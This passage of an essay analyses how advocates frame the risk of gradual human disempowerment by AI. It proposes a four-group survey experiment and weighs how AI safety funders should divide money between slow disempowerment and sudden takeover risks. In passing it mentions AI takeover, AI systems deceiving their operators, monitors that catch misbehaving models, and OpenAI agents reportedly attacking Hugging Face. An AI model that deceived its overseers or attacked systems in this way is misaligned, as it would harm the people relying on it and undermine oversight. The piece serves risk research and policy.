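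Ownership and governance policies are the most likely to preserve influence, but a campaign that simply follows the polls will tend to leave them out. CSAIP warns that the most popular policies may not be the best, and suggests that people find new forms of taxation and ownership unfamiliar. But there is some room for persuasion. In the survey Ramamurti describes, the most common answer to who should own robots and AI systems was that every citizen should own an equal share.

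Bores's campaigns show how the description of a problem can suggest the remedy. In April 2026, the candidate responded to fears about jobs with a plan to share the gains from AI, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). In September, the poll for his new organisation was about power, and its message was that the public should decide. A politician can want both, but voters who hear only about jobs have little reason to ask for the power to decide.

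Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns about everyday harms could stall at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, and could provoke opponents to dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. But they hope that anger about many separate harms will combine, as worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". Outrage over suicides linked to chatbots might then lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers.

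Those measures would help with a sudden takeover, because an auditor who checks a chatbot for its effect on teenagers could also check it for deception. They would do less about gradual disempowerment, since a model can pass every audit, obey its users perfectly and still replace the workers whose labour gave them bargaining power. So even if the hoped-for chain of events happens, it leads mostly to rules about AI product safety, which hardly address how much of a country's work and government depends on AI.

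Campaigns about present harms still have advantages. People with a secure income can spend more time on politics, and taxes on AI companies leave them less money for lobbying. Voters who have won one fight over AI may also be more ready for the next, unless they conclude the problem is solved.

| Description | Evidence on public response | Likely demands | Likely effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
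| Sudden extinction | Last of six themes in October 2025; more believable to focus groups that heard about the break-in | Testing, containment, kill switches | Small, unless people can manage without AI |
| Jobs and children | Best of six themes | Retraining, guaranteed jobs, age limits | Small, if AI could do the work anyway |
| Comfortable loss of influence | Strong reaction to a dependency warning in one British experiment | Human review, limits on dependency | Direct |
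| Who is in charge | Popular with both parties in an advocacy group's poll | Public control of AI companies | Direct, but competition may continue |
| Present harms, then future ones | Persuasive in focus groups | Whatever the last step proposes | Depends on the last step |

An advocate can avoid some of this trade-off by choosing present harms in which people have already lost influence. If an AI system rejects a woman's benefits claim and she can't get any official to reconsider it, she has a concrete problem today, and the obvious remedy is a right to appeal to a person who can decide the case. Wuttke and colleagues found that a warning about decisions people can't challenge raised participants' sense of losing control almost as much as the warning about dependency. The advocate can then turn to the future, as Engagious recommends, and ask what happens when the office no longer employs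 anyone who could hear the appeal. Nobody has tested this combination, so it is only a reasonable guess that it would work.

### Adding suffering that may not come

Advocates may be tempted to add mass poverty to a scenario in which people lose influence but stay comfortable, because suffering gets attention. The Blue Rose script opens with the claim that "AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), published by ITIF, a think tank that generally favours new technology, objects that this figure has no credible basis. It also accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation", because the firm measured how well such advertisements win support for Democrats.

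ITIF has its own politics, but it is right about the 75% figure. Some forecasters do expect AI to be able to do nearly all work within a few years, but that doesn't mean employers will have laid off three quarters of their staff by then. The script presents those layoffs to voters as an established projection. ITIF is less convincing when it dismisses a question about AI more intelligent than people as science fiction, and that objection is weaker now than it was in March.

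ITIF also criticises a question in which people had to choose between helping workers and giving incentives to technology companies, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". An advocate can learn very little from the answers, and relying on them would mislead her as well as others.

False predictions of suffering are especially harmful to this cause. If an advocate tells people that AI will make them poor, and their incomes rise instead, they will conclude, just as they are losing influence, that she was wrong about AI in general. Manipulating voters to protect their power to decide for themselves is also somewhat self-defeating.

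She can honestly talk about suffering, because people's comfort might not last, and without influence they might be unable to do anything if it ended. She should say that the probability of this is unknown. She should also admit that AI may improve people's lives. This would probably not weaken her warning much, because everyone who read a warning in the British experiment had also read about the benefits, and most of them still wanted less AI in government.

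An advocate who wants chatbots to be safer for teenagers can honestly campaign for that. But if she mainly wants to stop ministries from becoming dependent on AI, and uses parents' fears for that purpose without telling them her aim, they will have good reason to distrust her when they find out.

### A four-group experiment

Advocates could more easily choose how to describe the risk if researchers ran the experiment suggested earlier, which varies comfort and speed separately. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups and give each group a different version of a scenario. Every version would end in 2050 with AI systems making the important decisions in government and business, and people no longer able to change or reverse those decisions.

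| | Living standards double | Living standards halve |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | Offices hand over decisions one by one over 24 years | Offices hand over decisions one by one over 24 years |
| **Sudden** | Offices hand over all the decisions in one month of 2050 | Offices hand over all the decisions in one month of 2050 |

The loss is complete at the same date in every version, so people can't find the slow one less urgent merely because it ends later. No version has a villain, because an AI system that seized power on purpose might cause alarm for that reason alone. In the sudden versions, the government instead hands over power during an emergency. This makes them less like a typical takeover, and a later experiment could include a villain.

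Participants should read the story as something to imagine, not as a forecast. Menon and Zhang's forecasts of when AI would replace workers hardly changed anyone's expectations, and Menon told UC Merced that Americans' beliefs about automation risks are "stubborn". Researchers could ask participants separately how likely they think the story is.

They should also ask separately how bad the outcome would be, whether the government needs to act now, and where the problem ranks among others. They could measure behavior as well as opinions by letting participants donate part of a small bonus to a group working on the problem. They could also test whether participants favor the wrong remedy by asking them to divide 100 points among retraining, income support, safety tests and keeping officials able to overrule AI.

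Such an experiment has to be fairly large. If the share of people who want action now is p₁ in one group and p₂ in another, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. To tell 50% from 55%, researchers need about 1,560 people in each group, or 6,240 across all four groups. Wuttke and colleagues paid each participant £0.90 for a survey of about six and a half minutes. At that rate, payments would total about £5,600, plus the survey panel's fees. A national campaign built on the wrong message would cost far more.

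With those numbers, researchers could detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points between everyone who read a comfortable version and everyone who read a painful one. Comfort and slowness might also lower urgency more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. Detecting an extra drop of five points would take about twice the sample, or 12,500 people.

A short text may also fail to change anyone's views, whatever it describes. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks to check whether a single reading session can change views at all. It also measures people's opinions before and after they read, which helps separate the effect of the text from what they already thought. The four-group experiment could use both methods and add a fifth group that reads about something unrelated.

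If comfort lowered urgency most, advocates would do best to discuss whether the comfort would last. If slowness lowered it most, they could point to abilities that people still have or have already lost, such as getting a human official to reconsider a decision. If all four groups were equally alarmed, the main obstacle would be that most people have never heard of the problem.

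## Dividing money and research effort between slow and sudden risks

A large AI safety funder could pay for the four-group experiment with a tiny share of its budget. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funders. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

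### What the money pays for

Coefficient Giving doesn't say how much of this goes to gradual disempowerment, and the grants it singles out mostly concern other dangers. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years and is adding work on the economics of AI. That work is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment, because measuring people's economic influence will require such data. Coefficient Giving has also committed more than $150 million to biosecurity so far in 2026, some of it relevant to the misuse of AI.

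No total exists for spending on either slow or sudden risks across all funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the main funders' budgets, which add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice, for example when one funder gives to another. The digest sorts the money by funder, so it doesn't show how much goes to slow risks.

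Public money in the United Kingdom is easier to divide. The AI Security Institute, a government body, leads a fund for research on making AI act as intended. *The Alignment Project*, published by the institute, puts the first round at over £27 million for more than 60 projects. Companies supplied part of that, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for the summer, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes another £5 million from the institute for work on misuse and security.

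The institute's programme closest to gradual disempowerment is on "systemic" safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications, with grants of up to £200,000 each. Judging by the descriptions, about four of them bear on people's influence over institutions or their ability to do without AI. These four look at AI in local government, AI in judicial decisions, training for union workers, and how automation affects operators' skills. Most of the others cover subjects such as telecom networks, wearable devices and self-driving vehicles. If all four received the maximum, their grants would total £800,000, about 3% of what the Alignment Project awarded.

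A few other funding programmes cover related topics. In October 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, invited proposals to counter AI-driven concentration of power and promote "meaningful human agency". *Scaling Trust*, from the British government research agency ARIA, funds work on AI agents that can coordinate securely on people's behalf. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving funding call on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

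| Programme | Amount | What it could protect | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Up to $4 million | People's power against a few AI owners | Control that passes to nobody |
| ARIA | Nearly £50 million | People's ability to bargain through AI agents | Their influence over the state |
| Coefficient Giving's wellbeing call | $10–30 million | Health and living standards | A say in decisions |
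| Astralis Foundation | Around $10 million | Smaller countries' say over AI | Citizens' say within those countries |

Together these programmes total roughly $100 million over several years. That is a poor estimate of spending on gradual disempowerment, because most of the money will go to other things and the table omits small grants to people who study the problem directly. Someone could get a better figure by reading the grants in Manifund's *Trace*, a public database, and sorting them by the risk they address.

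### What researchers and advisers think

Nobody seems to have asked AI safety researchers how they would divide resources between slow and sudden risks. In a 2021 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, researchers disagreed a lot about which route to an AI catastrophe was most likely. The routes included one based on Christiano's "whimper". But the survey predates ChatGPT, and it covered likelihood rather than funding. In December 2026, Garg sorted the projects of four AI safety fellowships by research theme in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. This count helps show what new researchers learn to work on, but not what their mentors would choose if funding weren't a constraint, because mentors tend to offer projects that somebody will fund.

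People choosing a career in the field often consult 80,000 Hours. Its profile, *Gradual Disempowerment*, calls the problem potentially very important and is labelled "exploratory", which refers to how deeply the organisation has investigated the problem, not how serious it thinks the problem is. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are and doesn't know which interventions would work best. It mainly recommends more research, some of it by historians, economists, sociologists and political scientists. It also thinks some people should probably focus on the problem, which supports a small field, but one with more than a minimal share of money and researchers.

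Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so if the two agree about what deserves money, a donor should give that less weight than two independent opinions.

### Why it gets so little

Funders seldom publicly explain why they didn't make a grant, so any account of why slow risks get less money is partly a guess. Lower perceived urgency is probably one reason. Coefficient Giving says it is moving faster because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. That could justify spending on either risk, but preventing a takeover has an obvious deadline, unlike preventing a gradual loss of influence.

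Some funders may think the risk is less likely. Davidson estimates that if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than the alternatives, which would support a smaller budget for that risk.

A third possible explanation is the lack of a plan. Kulveit and colleagues admit in *Gradual Disempowerment* that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Nobody has a proven way to align AI far more capable than people either, yet Resolution still got $160 million. But alignment researchers do have an obvious next step, since they can train a model, try a method on it and see what happens. A funder who asks for a complete solution to gradual disempowerment is holding it to a stricter standard than alignment, but she can reasonably ask what a researcher would do with the first year's money.

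Results are also harder to measure for work on slow risks. Redwood Research can count how often a monitor catches a misbehaving model, but a programme that keeps a tax office able to work without AI might succeed for 20 years with no visible result except that the office still works.

Connor Williams (2026) suggests a less flattering explanation in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, which argues that effective altruism, the movement behind much of this philanthropy, is too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future. Donors who don't much mind a handover would have little reason to pay to prevent one. The financial ties may soon grow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of AI safety funding, estimated at $40 billion a year, depends on the stock-market listings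 of two AI companies.

These ties don't prove that funders favour the industry. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Still, a donor whose fortune is in AI shares loses little by funding research that makes AI more reliable, which may even increase sales. The donor could lose more by funding research that concludes ministries should buy less AI.

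There may also be too few people to fund. Coefficient Giving says its staff's time is the main limit on its work, and its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, describes talent as the bottleneck. Funders can only support groups that exist, and people rarely start one without some prospect of money.

### The case for sudden risks first

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose everything at once. In Phase 2, they have to keep effective control of the future even though AI is better than they are at nearly everything. Since humanity reaches Phase 2 only if it succeeds in Phase 1, it seems to follow that money should go to Phase 1 first.

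The conclusion doesn't follow from the order alone. If a is the chance of getting through Phase 1 and b is the chance of then getting through Phase 2, the chance of a good outcome is a × b. If a is 70% and b is 50%, that chance is 35%. Raising a by ten percentage points gives 40% (0.8 × 0.5), while raising b by ten points gives 42% (0.7 × 0.6). Failure in either phase would waste the work done on the other. If a percentage point costs the same in both phases, the money does more good in whichever phase people are less likely to get through.

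Mowshowitz separates the two phases but doesn't dismiss the second. He considers gradual disempowerment the default outcome if the world gets through Phase 1, and knows of no good solution. Someone who agrees with him should think b is low, which makes work on Phase 2 more valuable.

A better argument for starting with sudden risks is that donors can move their money later. They could spend on preventing an AI takeover now and turn to gradual disempowerment once the first danger has passed. That works if the two risks come one after the other and delaying work on the second does little harm. But they overlap, since firms and ministries are already handing decisions to AI while alignment remains unsolved.

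Whether the work can wait also depends on what kind of work it is. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why it could be valuable to spend philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. If AI will soon do a year's research for very little money, donors should save some of their funds for it. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

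Each argument fits a different kind of work. AI could draft a law on human review in 2029 at least as well as a lawyer could today. But no amount of AI labour in 2029 could establish how well a benefits office worked in 2026, before it came to depend on AI, unless someone records that now.

Donors don't always have to choose, because some work reduces both risks. Auditors who can tell whether an AI system is deceiving its operators are useful against a takeover, and a country that wants to keep control of its ministries needs them too. Hospitals that can run without AI could survive both a sudden shutdown and a slow loss of skill. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that represent people's interests while staying competitive, and ARIA's programme could produce some of the technology they need.

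Alignment research is harder to classify because it can both reduce and worsen gradual disempowerment. It helps by making AI systems that act on people's behalf trustworthy enough to be useful to them. But it also removes one of the best reasons a ministry has for not handing more decisions to AI. A funder who counts all alignment research as work on gradual disempowerment will overstate how much she is doing about it.

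### How large a share

Even a much less likely risk can deserve a noticeable share of the budget. Take an illustrative funder with a budget B who spends x on the slow risk and the rest on sudden risks. Assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of spending buys the same amount of progress. The total benefit is:

V = w₁ ln(x) + w₂ ln(B − x)

Here w₁ is the weight of the slow risk and w₂ is the weight of the sudden ones. Each weight is the probability of the risk multiplied by how much would be lost and by how tractable the problem is. The funder does best when the last dollar does equal good on both sides, so that w₁/x = w₂/(B − x). The slow risk's share is then:

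x/B = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

If the slow risk is one tenth as likely as the sudden one and the two are otherwise equal, their weights are 1 and 10, so the slow risk gets one eleventh of the budget, about 9%.

The funder can include delay in the same formula by multiplying each weight by the fraction of the work's value that would be lost if she postponed it. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

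| Change to the example | w₁/w₂ | Slow risk's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 9% |
| Slow risk is twice as tractable | 0.2 | 17% |
| Slow risk is half as tractable | 0.05 | 5% |
| Delay wastes all the value of slow-risk work but half that of sudden-risk work | 0.2 | 17% |
| Delay wastes a tenth of the value of slow-risk work but all that of sudden-risk work | 0.01 | 1% |
| Slow risk is twice as tractable, and delay wastes all its value but half that of sudden-risk work | 0.4 | 29% |
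| A comfortable loss of influence is only a quarter as bad | 0.025 | 2% |

The share also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If progress grew with the square root of spending, the best division would follow the squares of the weights, and the slow risk would get one part in 101, or about 1%. If returns didn't diminish at all, it would get nothing. Nobody knows which curve is right for either field. Logarithmic returns are a common rough assumption, but they make the first dollar spent in a field infinitely valuable, when real fields often need enough money for a few salaries before they produce anything.

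The one-eleventh share applies to all funders' combined spending, not to each funder's budget. Funders expect to spend $1.8 billion in 2026, and one eleventh of that is about $160 million. If they spend only $20 million on gradual disempowerment (an invented figure), the formula implies that the next dollar does about nine times as much good there as on sudden risks, because gradual disempowerment is neglected. The formula already accounts for this neglect, so a funder shouldn't also raise their estimate of the slow risk's tractability on those grounds.

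A field this small probably couldn't spend another $140 million well in one year. A donor persuaded by the example would do better to fund the good projects she can find, pay for some training, and increase the budget as more groups appear.

### Projects ready for funding

Several useful projects don't require a theory of how to stop gradual disempowerment. Each could start with a small team and produce something a funder could inspect.

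| Project | What it would deliver |
|---|---|
| Sort existing AI safety grants by risk | The missing total for gradual disempowerment, updated every year |
| Ask AI safety researchers to divide 100 points among risks and give their reasons | The first direct evidence of how they would allocate money, and whether they disagree about probability, tractability or delay |
| Run the four-group experiment | Separate estimates of how much comfort and slowness lower urgency |
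| Record how well public offices work before they adopt AI | Baselines for later tests of whether staff can take tasks back |
| Collect data on decisions that companies leave to AI | A published series that legislators could use to set warning signs |
| Draft laws on appeals, human review and shared ownership of AI | Texts that a legislature could pass if a warning sign is crossed |
| Build AI delegates and test them in negotiations | Measurements of how faithfully they represent people and how much they lose to less scrupulous agents |
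| Simulate economies of obedient AI agents | Conditions in which people lose influence even though every agent follows instructions |

The last project would be a modest start on what Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", the study of how to keep whole systems of people and AI serving human values. A simulation can't prove that a real economy would behave the same way, but it could show whether a proposed safeguard, such as a tax on AI revenue, fails even under favourable assumptions before a country tries it.

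Researchers who want to do this work can apply to ARIA, which accepts proposals for tools and fundamental research at any time and reviews them every quarter. This might suit the work on delegates. They can also apply to Coefficient Giving, which lists ideas for new organisations in *Build something important* but welcomes other ideas too. Applicants there will have to explain how their project reduces catastrophic risk, which may be harder for those working on a comfortable loss of influence than for those working on takeover.

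A funder who can afford only one of the larger projects at first should choose the baselines. The simulations could start two years late and still produce the same results, but by then many of the offices would have adopted AI, and it would be too late to collect their baselines.
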